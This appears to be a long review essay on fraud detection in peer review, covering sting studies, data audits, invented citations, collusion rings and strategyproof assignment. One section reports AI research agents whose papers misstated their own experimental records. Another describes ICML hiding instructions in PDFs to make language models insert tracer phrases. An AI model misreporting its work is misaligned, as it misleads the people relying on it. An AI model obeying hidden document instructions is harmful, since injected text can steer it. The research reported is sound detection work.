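Length is even easier to manipulate. Longer reviews may be better on average when nobody is trying to impress an evaluator, because a careful reviewer has more to say. But if reviewers benefit from high ratings, they can pad their reviews to get them, which makes length a worse guide to quality. Goldberg and colleagues note that language models also favour longer answers as judges, and that training a model on these judges' ratings can teach it to write longer answers.

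## Fraud tests and audits of published papers

Rosalyn Yalow asked how anyone knows that data are not fabricated, a question that is hard to answer from a manuscript alone. Researchers have studied it with sting studies, which use fabricated papers, and with audits of real ones. The audits show that reviewers miss many problems visible on the page, and that false data in clinical trials are usually found only when somebody examines the underlying records.

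### A fake paper sent to 304 journals

The best-known sting study appeared in *Science* in 2013. John Bohannon, a biologist and science writer, spent ten months submitting fake papers with blatant scientific flaws to 304 open-access journals, according to Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open-access publishing* (2013). Open-access journals are free to read, and many charge authors a fee. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62% among those that had decided, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct.

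That figure does not represent journals in general, because Bohannon took 137 of the 304 targets from a list of possibly predatory publishers, which collect fees without providing proper review. It is also a poor measure of how well reviewers perform, because many of the journals do not seem to have used any. Bohannon's article reported no sign of peer review behind about 60% of the decisions, and only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on the paper's scientific problems.

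The study also had no control group. In *The Science "Sting"*, Harnad (2013) pointed out that Bohannon could not blame open access without also submitting the paper to subscription journals of similar age and standing, though Harnad still expected the open-access journals to do worse. Bohannon also didn't send a sound paper to the same journals, so nobody can tell how much the flaws reduced the chance of acceptance.

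### Problems visible in the published paper

Audits avoid the artificiality of a sting because they examine real papers. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) checked the images in 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals and found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of the papers. They judged that at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The papers' reviewers had the same images, and comparing two pictures takes little knowledge of the biology.

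Software can check some statistics in a similar way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tools. Statcheck recalculates a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) from the other figures reported with it. Run on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible given the number of participants. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 cannot be right. Most such inconsistencies are honest mistakes, and both tools will pass a fabricated dataset if its author calculated the statistics correctly.

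Chance makes the groups in a randomised trial differ a little at the start, but the differences should be neither too large nor too small. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, used this to screen the published averages of more than 5,000 trials and found extremely improbable ones in more than 80, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’*.

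Invented references are easier to confirm. Language models sometimes generate references to papers that do not exist, and authors leave them in. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 such references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. One reference gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname". Others were harder to spot, such as a reference whose link led to a real paper with a different title and authors.

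*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three computational linguistics conferences over two years and found a steep rise in hallucinated citations. *GhostCite* (2026) covers a wider set of conferences, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one invented or untraceable reference |
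|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% (20 of 7,236) |
| Sakai and colleagues | The same conferences, 2025 | 2.59% (275 of 10,606) |
| Ansari | NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% (53 of 4,841) |
| *GhostCite* | Several conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 0.86% (486 of 56,381) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |

The true shares are probably higher. Sakai and colleagues, for example, checked only references that seemed to point to the main computational linguistics archive or to a large preprint server.

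The reviewers probably missed most of the invented references because they did not look them up, which anyone can do with a search engine. The median paper in the audit had 39 references, and reviewers have only a few hours for everything. Most of the affected papers contained just one or two suspicious references among many real ones. Sakai and colleagues, however, suggest that only reviewers who know the cited work well are likely to notice an invented reference.

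An invented reference does not prove fraud, because authors may copy it from a search tool or another paper. Ansari traced one to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Automatic flags are even weaker evidence. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but their manual check confirmed an invented reference in only 295. In the *GhostCite* audit, about half of the 2,530 flagged references were valid.

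### Statistical tests on one trial's raw data

None of these checks would catch a fabricator who kept the published numbers consistent. In *Show us the data (part 2)*, Wager (2013) considered it unrealistic to expect stricter reviewing, checklists or published study plans to catch deliberate fabrication. Wager supported the BMJ's new policy of requiring raw data, which give reviewers and readers a better chance of detecting fabrication.

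Some of the BMJ's reviewers doubted a trial of a diet rich in fruit and vegetables for 831 heart patients, because the p-values did not match the averages and sample sizes in the manuscript. The journal asked for the original data, which arrived on handwritten sheets, and commissioned Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues to analyse them. *Are these data real?* (2005) reports their analysis and, for comparison, the same tests on data from 838 patients in a drug trial that nobody suspected.

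They used only measurements taken before treatment began, when random allocation should make the two groups alike except for chance. They compared the groups' averages, then how widely the patients in each group varied. For the third test, they looked at the last digit of every number. People who record measurements by hand tend to round to favourite digits such as 0 or 5. This is innocent, but it should happen equally in both groups.

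| Measurements that differed significantly between the groups | Diet trial | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 of 22 | 0 of 5 |
| Variation | 16 of 22 | 0 of 5 |
| Pattern of last digits | 14 of 22 | 0 of 5 |

Chance should produce about one significant difference in 22 comparisons. In the diet trial, the average height was almost the same in both groups, at about 165 cm, but the standard deviation was 6.9 cm in one and 3.9 cm in the other. A reader comparing only the averages would have seen nothing wrong. The probability of a difference in variation that large arising by chance was about 1 in 10¹⁶.

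Al-Marzouki and colleagues considered two innocent or less serious explanations. The first was that somebody might have interfered with the allocation, for instance by steering sicker patients into one group. That would shift the averages of related measurements together, but here some averages differed enormously between the groups and others not at all. It also would not explain the differences in variation. The second was that different people might have recorded the two groups' data, which could explain the last digits but would barely affect the averages. The researchers concluded that the data were fabricated or falsified.

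The drug trial is a limited comparison because it provided only five measurements. The case against the diet trial rests more on how extreme its own numbers were than on that comparison. Even so, the BMJ's accompanying editorial, *Investigating allegations of scientific misconduct*, described the wider doubts about the same researcher's work as unresolved after attempts to have them investigated failed.

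### Hundreds of trials with and without patient data

Estimating how often raw data would change a reviewer's mind takes more than one suspicious trial. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), who was an editor of the journal, assessed all 526 randomised trials that it received between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had individual patient data for 153 of them, in a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement.

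| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

"False data" included copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" when its false data seemed bad enough that a journal would have retracted the paper if someone had found them after publication.

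The two groups of trials were not comparable. At first, Carlisle asked for patient data only when something looked wrong, such as text copied from another paper, a mismatch with the registered plan, or earlier false data from the same authors. In early 2019 the journal began asking for data from every trial from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts (China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey). Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore come from which authors the journal asked for data.

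Carlisle's tables allow a fairer comparison between earlier and later submissions from the same places. They give full figures for China, Egypt, India, Japan and South Korea, and the following counts include every trial, with or without a spreadsheet:

| Trials from the five countries | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 179 | 115 |
| With individual patient data | 13 (7%) | 99 (86%) |
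| With false data, in Carlisle's judgment | 12 (7%) | 44 (38%) |

Fabrication in these countries is unlikely to have become more than five times as common within a year or two. Most of the increase must have come from Carlisle having the spreadsheets, or becoming more suspicious or more skilled at reading them.

A spreadsheet helps mainly because it contains much more data than the paper. According to Carlisle, a trial report typically gives about ten summary numbers on the patients' condition at the start, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, plotted columns to look for repeated sequences, and recalculated the reported results. Single values rarely looked true or false, but patterns often did. The few zombies that Carlisle identified without patient data had unusually obvious faults. In one, all 32 reported percentages corresponded to even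 numbers of patients. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong.

Summary statistics were a poor guide to which trials needed a closer look. Of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 had unremarkable averages at the start of the trial (a combined p-value above 0.01). A journal that asked for patient data only when those averages looked odd would have missed most of them.

The results depend heavily on the judgment of one person, Carlisle, who calls this the paper's most important problem. Nobody else assessed the trials independently, and Carlisle knew who had written them and where. Carlisle acknowledges that this may have magnified a bias against Chinese and Egyptian submissions. Some of the false data seemed to be honest mistakes, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected the errors.

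Carlisle also missed problems when he had the spreadsheets. In one case, repeated sequences of numbers became apparent only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another, the journal published a trial after five revisions and received the patient data only afterwards. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet and found copied blocks of data by sorting the patients by age, height and weight.

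Some of these trials were published despite being rejected. Carlisle found that 24 trials with false data had been published, 15 of them zombies, and that only three of the 24 had appeared in *Anaesthesia*. Confidentiality rules prevented the journal's editors from warning other journals about the trials they had rejected.

The journal later made its requests much less selective, asking for patient data and statistical code from every randomised trial it sent to reviewers between June 2023 and February 2024 (*Ask, and it shall be given you*). In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) studied trials submitted to the same journal and also found that identifying a problematic one often depends on individual patient data. The problematic trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them from the rest.

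### Why the rate of undetected fraud is unknown

Every audit counts only the fraud that somebody found. If a share *f* of papers is fraudulent and an audit detects a share *d* of those, the audit will report

*f* × *d*,

assuming that it makes no false accusations. An audit that finds fraud in 4% of papers could have caught all of it, or it could have caught a tenth of the fraud in a literature where 40% of papers are fraudulent. Carlisle's results show how much *d* can change when the same person gets better evidence.

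Calculating how often reviewers catch fraud requires knowing how many fraudulent papers they stopped and how many they let through. Published papers can provide only a minimum for the number let through, and no information about the number stopped. In a sting study, the experimenters know how many fake papers they submitted, but those fakes may be much cruder than the work of someone whose career depends on deceiving reviewers.

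Expert opinion is little help in judging how common fabrication is. In a survey in Al-Marzouki's thesis, *A statistical investigation of fraud and misconduct in clinical trials*, experts judged that fabrication was unlikely to occur. They may have been right about most journals, but they may also have been unaware of fraud that nobody had caught.

Two auditors working separately could estimate the number of fraudulent papers somewhat better, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one auditor finds *a* fraudulent papers, the other finds *b*, and *m* papers are on both lists, the total is about *ab*/*m*. For example, lists of 40 and 30 papers with 20 in common suggest a total of 60, ten more than the auditors found between them. But if both auditors notice the same clumsy fakes and miss the same careful ones, the estimate will be too low. Carlisle worked alone, so there is no second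 list to compare with his.

### Papers written by AI agents

Records are easier to obtain when the author is an AI agent, because its code, logs and result files can be saved automatically. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers, 15 in total. Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies and submitted a paper for each, with its code and logs. An AI judge (GPT-6 Astra) compared every paper with those records, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check.

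A paper failed the check if it broke any one of several rules. Typical failures included reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and reporting ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. Only three agents had any papers pass: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether a high failure rate meant that the agents had invented results by tracing individual numbers from the papers back to the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction mistakes. Of the remaining 211 results, 158 came from the right place in the files and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 existed in the files but belonged to something else, and six had no source there. After adjusting for how they had chosen the numbers, the researchers estimated that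 about 81% of unsupported results were misplaced numbers from the files.

Some agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or a single run as the average of three. One agent reported that its method increased the number of certain quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching number in its files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. A reviewer who had only the paper would have little chance of noticing the error, because the number is plausible and nothing in the text contradicts it.

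Even with the files, a reviewer could easily accept an unsupported result by only searching for its number. That search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported results, because most of the numbers were somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers to check whether the match is a coincidence.

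The program approved 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were correct. Most of the 126 results it did not approve were also correct, so treating every number that could not be traced as fabricated would produce more false accusations than correct ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all of the correct results, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

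The overall failure rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-judge 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed six. The hand-labelled numbers are better evidence about the kind of error, although two of the researchers did the labelling themselves.

Carlisle reported how many problems a judge would find without the records, but neither team did, so there is no AI equivalent of the 2% figure. Tracing a number back to the records also shows only that it came from the experiment the paper describes, not that the experiment was well designed.

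### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs have no hidden data, but checking every step can be too much work for any reviewer. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, originally filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code.

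The translation served as an audit of literature that mathematicians had relied on for decades. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. Another 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the steps towards the classification. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in the theorem's 1986 proof is false, and a particular finite group is a counterexample. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof takes a different route around the problem. The work also produced a new result in group theory.

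Mathematicians had accepted a correct classification, even though some of the arguments for it contained mistakes. That is a much better outcome than accepting a trial with invented patients. The audit doesn't give a detection rate for the original reviewers, because nobody knows how many errors they caught before publication.

Formal checking leaves people with the smaller task of making sure that the computer proved the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2). The statement in the example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it.

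About 5,600 lines of code define the terms used in the classification theorem. A specialist could read those far more easily than 15,000 pages of argument. Xena had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Xena considers the success of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

A formal proof also doesn't show that the argument in the original paper works. An AI system that translates a flawed argument may repair or replace it, and the computer will check only the new version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give several examples of such mismatches in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They argue, for instance, that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written version. A formal proof can therefore settle whether a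 theorem is true while leaving errors in the paper undiscovered, unless somebody records where the two differ, as Axiom did.

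## Studies of strategic reviewers and authors

Authors can deceive reviewers by fabricating data, but reviewers can also be dishonest, especially when their own papers are under review. ICML expects authors to review in return for having their work reviewed, and they must nominate a reviewer for each paper they submit. Many reviewers therefore judge their competitors, as do applicants for time on the ALMA telescope, who rank one another's proposals.

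In laboratory experiments, some people give rivals lower scores when they benefit from doing so. Nobody knows how often scientific reviewers do this, and limiting what dishonest reviewers can gain has proved easier than identifying them.

### What a dishonest reviewer gains

If a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, a reviewer can help their own paper by giving a rival's paper an unfairly low score, because each rejection leaves a place for another paper. The gain shrinks as the number of competitors grows. If a funder has two grants for four proposals, the third-best proposal is funded if either of the top two is rejected. At a conference that accepts 1,000 of 4,000 papers, getting one good paper rejected opens one place for the 3,000 papers that would otherwise miss out, so their chances rise by an average of only 1 in 3,000.

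Trading favours is much more rewarding at a large conference. A paper usually has three or four reviewers, so a friendly one provides a quarter or a third of its scores. If two authors each praise the other's paper, both gain a lot and everyone else loses. They can also trade favours across different conferences. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* that two honest reviewers can probably overrule one dishonest one, but two dishonest reviewers can probably overrule the only honest one. They also describe "torpedo reviewing", in which reviewers seek out papers they dislike to block them. A few people could hold back a whole line of research this way.

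### The art exhibition game

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports an experiment on how competition affects reviewers. One of the researchers also describes it in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article in The Conversation. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their creators money.

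In one version of the game, each displayed picture earned a fixed amount, so a rival's success did not reduce the reviewer's earnings. In the competitive version, the successful creators shared the reward. Some reviewers in this version deliberately gave lower scores to people who had chosen the same exhibition as they had. Reviewers also agreed less with one another.

The team asked 620 people outside the game to rate the pictures. By their ratings, reviewers under competition rejected many more good pictures and accepted fewer poor ones. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative, but did not raise their average creativity.

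The experiment shows that a shared reward can lead people to mark down rivals. It does not show how many scientists would do the same, because the participants had no scientific reputation to protect and a picture has no correct score.

Cooperation between authors and reviewers can also make peer review more accurate. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* found this in another laboratory game, in which players solved problems like those in a US graduate admissions test or decided whether to accept other players' solutions. The problems had right answers, which makes honest help easier to distinguish from favouritism.

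### A test for self-interested rankings

When a contest uses average scores, a reviewer who is also competing always benefits from giving every rival the lowest possible score. Rankings are harder to exploit because somebody has to come first, and the order that helps a reviewer most depends on how the reviewer's own work compares with the others'. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) uses this dependence to build a statistical test for strategic ranking, since an honest reviewer's ranking of other people's work should not depend on the reviewer's own submission.

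For each reviewer, the test takes the final position of the reviewer's own work and subtracts the average position it would have had if the reviewer had ranked others' work at random. First place is position 1, so a negative difference means the ranking helped the reviewer. The test adds up these differences across all reviewers, then recalculates the total many times as if the reviewers had written different submissions. If the real total is lower than about 95% of the recalculated totals, the result counts as evidence of strategic behaviour. The false positive rate is at most 5%, provided reviewers receive work at random and the errors in honest rankings are unrelated to the reviewer's own work.

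To evaluate the test, the researchers asked 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University to cheat in a game. Each of 20 players had a number from 1 to 20 for the quality of their submission, and ranked four others whose numbers they could see. In the first four rounds the students played against honest computer players, and in the fifth against each other. The researchers then drew 1,000 random sets of 20 students for each round and counted how often the test detected the cheating.

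| Cheating detected | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test can use impartial rankings to check whether each student's ranking would have improved that student's own position if the other reviewers had been honest. Without impartial rankings, it has to compare the ranking with others that are also dishonest, and it detects only cheating that succeeds. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment in which few students could improve their position. The test did better in simulations with other assignments.

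The test needs impartial rankings, which a teacher can supply by marking the homework. A conference would need extra reviewers with no papers of their own in the competition. Their rankings would contain errors, although in simulations the test still worked with a fair amount of error. The test shows only that a group contains strategic reviewers, so organisers can't use it to accuse any individual.

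### Strategyproof rules

Organisers can instead remove the reward for harsh reviews. A rule is strategyproof if no reviewer's report can affect the fate of their own paper. Let *r*ᵢ be the report from reviewer *i*, *r*₋ᵢ everyone else's reports, and *F*ᵢ the decision on reviewer *i*'s own paper. The rule is strategyproof if

*F*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) = *F*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ′, *r*₋ᵢ)

for every reviewer, every pair of reports *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ′ that the reviewer might submit, and every set of reports from the others. This is not enough to make a rule good. As *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) notes, a conference that ignored its reviewers and gave out fixed, arbitrary verdicts would be strategyproof.

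The usual method divides the authors into two groups. Everyone reviews papers from the other group, and the organisers choose the winners in each group separately. A reviewer's scores then affect only the competition in the other group.

Suppose Ana and Ben study computer vision, Chen and Dina study language, and each has written one paper and will review one. A reviewer's expertise is 0.9 out of 1 for a paper in their own field and 0.3 for one in the other. The organisers will accept two papers. If they use groups, they will accept one from each group.

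| Groups | Best average expertise | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | – |
| Ana and Ben; Chen and Dina | 0.3 | 67% |
| Ana and Chen; Ben and Dina | 0.9 | 0% |
| Ana and Dina; Ben and Chen | 0.9 | 0% |

Choosing randomly among the three divisions gives an average of 0.7, a loss of 22%. Even a good division has another drawback, because if Ana and Chen wrote the two best papers and are in the same group, one of them will lose to a weaker paper.

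A careful division can't always avoid losing expertise. Imagine three people, each of whom is the only expert on the next one's paper, in a circle. Any division into two groups puts two of them together and loses one of the three matches. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, proved that if everyone writes one paper and reviews *k*, the best division may keep no more than

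(*k* + 1) / (2*k* + 1)

of the expertise in the worst case. That is two-thirds for one review each and four-sevenths for three. With 2*k* + 1 groups instead of two, the organisers can keep all of it, but they must then choose winners within much smaller groups.

On data from ICLR 2018, the losses were far below the worst case. When the data were simplified so that each reviewer had one paper, a random division lost less than 20% of the expertise, and the best two-group method lost less than 1% with one review each. With the real authorship, where co-authors must stay in the same group, the loss was 11.7%. It fell to 8.9% when the researchers excused from reviewing 53 prolific authors who had linked many others together. The groups had similar scores and acceptance rates, so separate decisions would probably have done little harm.

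Strategyproof rules may also make reviewers less careful, since their reviews no longer affect their own papers' chances. The rules also don't stop reviewers from trading favours. In the best divisions of the example, Ana and Ben review each other's papers, which is what they would want if they had agreed to trade praise.

### Manipulated bids and collusion rings

Reviewers who want to trade favours first need to be assigned each other's papers. Many computer science conferences ask reviewers to "bid" on the papers they would like to review. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports that 77.4% of assignments at AAAI 2021, another large AI conference, went to reviewers who had bid for the paper. The organisers estimated that 79.3% of those assignments might not have happened without the bids.

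Investigators have caught groups at several computer science conferences hiding conflicts of interest and bidding for one another's papers. The public accounts of these cases are vague, so researchers testing a detection method have to create their own examples of cheating.

In the 2022 study, Jecmen and colleagues asked students to bid on 28 invented paper titles, first honestly and then to try to get particular papers. Of the 31 who completed the second part, 20 used strategies that always secured at least one of the papers they wanted in simulated assignments. Three simple detection programs then ranked reviewers by how suspicious their bids looked. On average, one program placed the cheating students a quarter of the way down its list, while the other two placed them about halfway down, as a random order would. One of these two, which looked for pairs who bid on each other's papers, did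 very well in simulations of a conference with 5,000 papers, but it still missed some groups.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested more advanced methods, including two that had caught fraud in other settings. They inserted artificial collusion rings into bids from a 2021 AI conference and into a larger, partly synthetic dataset. Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best method's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If the method also named ten people, 31% would mean that about five were colluders and five were innocent.

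Honest researchers in a small field also bid on each other's papers, which makes a collusion ring hard to distinguish from a group of specialists. Members of rings that no detection method caught were assigned to review up to 30% of each other's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Other evidence, such as how closely a paper matches the reviewer's past work, might improve detection, but the study used only bids and authorship.

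Some conferences have therefore tried to make collusion harder without identifying the colluders. AAAI 2021 did not let two people review each other's papers, required geographic diversity among a paper's reviewers and set a minimum number of bids. These rules can lower reviewers' expertise in the papers they are assigned. If Ana and Ben are barred from reviewing each other's papers, as are Chen and Dina, the highest possible average expertise in the earlier example falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

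### Randomised assignment

The 2020 study by Jecmen and colleagues offers a more general defence, which limits the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be how well reviewer *i* matches paper *j*, and *f*ᵢⱼ the probability that *i* reviews *j*. The organisers choose the probabilities that maximise

Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*f*ᵢⱼ, subject to *f*ᵢⱼ ≤ *q*,

with the usual number of reviewers for each paper and a limit on each reviewer's workload. They then draw the actual assignment at random with those probabilities. However a reviewer bids, their chance of getting a particular paper is at most *q*.

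If *q* is 50% and each paper needs three reviewers, at least six people must have a chance of reviewing it. In an invented example, a paper's three best reviewers each have a match score of 0.9, and the next three have 0.7. Giving all six a 50% chance reduces the average score from 0.9 to 0.8, which is 89% of the original. On data from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the original match quality.

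The team also simulated a reviewer who bid dishonestly to get one paper. Under the standard method, a reviewer with the eighth-best match for the paper had no chance of getting it without bidding, but was certain to get it by bidding dishonestly. The cap reduced the dishonest bidder's chance to 50%. The team could not measure how much cheating the cap would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows who is cheating.

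A 50% cap still lets up to half of such attempts succeed, and it does not separately limit the chance that two colluders get the same paper. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable in general, but keeping members of the same institution off the same paper is easy. When the researchers put the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15 and allowed no two from a group on the same paper, match quality did not fall further.

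AAAI used randomisation for part of its reviewer assignment in 2022. Randomisation also lets a conference release its matching data without revealing for certain who reviewed which paper.

### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, but they have a reason to exaggerate how good the papers are. Asking them to rank their own papers avoids part of this problem, because an author can't rank every paper first. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 1,342 rankings, covering 2,592 papers, from authors who had submitted more than one paper to ICML 2023.

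The Isotonic Mechanism adjusts review scores to fit the author's ranking of their papers, changing the scores as little as possible in squared distance. Suppose an author's four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author considers the third better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

Honest ranking is best for authors if they know which of their papers are better and if each extra point of score is worth at least as much to them as the one before (a "convex" preference). Suppose an author expects scores of 8 and 4. An honest ranking leaves those scores unchanged, while a reversed one turns both into 6. The total stays the same, so lying helps only an author who prefers two middling scores to one high and one low. Honesty is better for an author who cares about a prize for papers scoring at least 8. But if the conference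 accepts every paper scoring at least 6, lying gets both papers accepted, so ordinary acceptance decisions can violate the convexity condition.

To measure accuracy, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. Most papers have several authors, whose rankings may conflict. Averaging the adjusted scores from all the authors' rankings reduced the squared error most, by 23.5%, but under this method, ranking honestly is not generally an author's best strategy. Two methods that can make it the best strategy reduced the error by 21.3% and 19.4%. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), which analyses data from the same experiment, reports gains of nearly 20% or more for authors with more than three papers.

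These gains show better agreement with other reviewers, which does not necessarily mean better judgment of the paper. Part of the improvement may come from averaging alone. When reviews are noisy and an author's papers are of similar quality, averaging two scores reduces error even if the author's ranking is random.

The rankings contained some information. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers scored 4.80 on average and their bottom-ranked ones 4.50. But for 42.2% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as well as the top-ranked one. Authors had ranked three of the six papers that won the conference's main award, and they placed each one first.

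ICML had told authors that their rankings would not affect decisions, and only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it could affect them. A professor might favour the paper of a student who needs a job. Su and colleagues therefore advise against using the adjusted scores to accept or reject papers for now. They suggest using the scores to find decisions that need a second look or papers that need another reviewer. They repeated the survey in 2024 and 2025, and collected 3,749 rankings in 2025.

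### Reviewers who broke rules on AI use

At ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed not to use language models, while others could use them to help understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers did not assign the stricter policy to anyone who had strongly preferred the other. Even so, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers under the stricter policy used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference.

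The organisers hid instructions in every submitted PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would be very unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

The method probably missed many violations. Most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in tests, but the organisers expected to catch mainly reviewers who gave a model the PDF and copied its answer. The 1% figure is a share of all reviews, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI must be higher. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' motives. Some reviewers may just have wanted to save time.

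ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer nominated for the paper had broken the rule. This penalty deliberately makes authors' success depend on their conduct as reviewers, whereas a strategyproof rule prevents it from depending on the scores they give. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who miss deadlines or submit poor reviews may also have all of their own papers rejected. ICLR required authors and reviewers at its 2026 conference to disclose any use of language models and announced penalties.

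Neither conference's rules show whether AI makes reviews better or worse. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to one of the two policies, partly to compare the outcomes.

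## Trials of training, checklists, discussion and AI help

Penalties and assignment rules can discourage dishonest reviewing, but honest reviewers also miss most of the errors in a paper. Journals and conferences have tried to help them with training, checklists, discussion and, more recently, AI. Boudreau concludes from the published experiments that such interventions often change what reviewers and authors do but have little effect on reviewers' core judgments.

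An aid improves checking if reviewers report more real flaws without reporting more imaginary ones. Few trials measured both. Most measured editors' ratings of reviews, the completeness of revised papers or agreement between reviewers. These can all improve while reviewers keep missing the same errors.

### Training and mentoring

Schroter and colleagues gave randomly chosen reviewers in their BMJ trial either a workshop or a self-taught training package between the first and second papers. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Training raised the detection rate from 24% to about 34%. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent.

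Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). The trial included no sound papers, so training may have made reviewers harsher as well as more observant.

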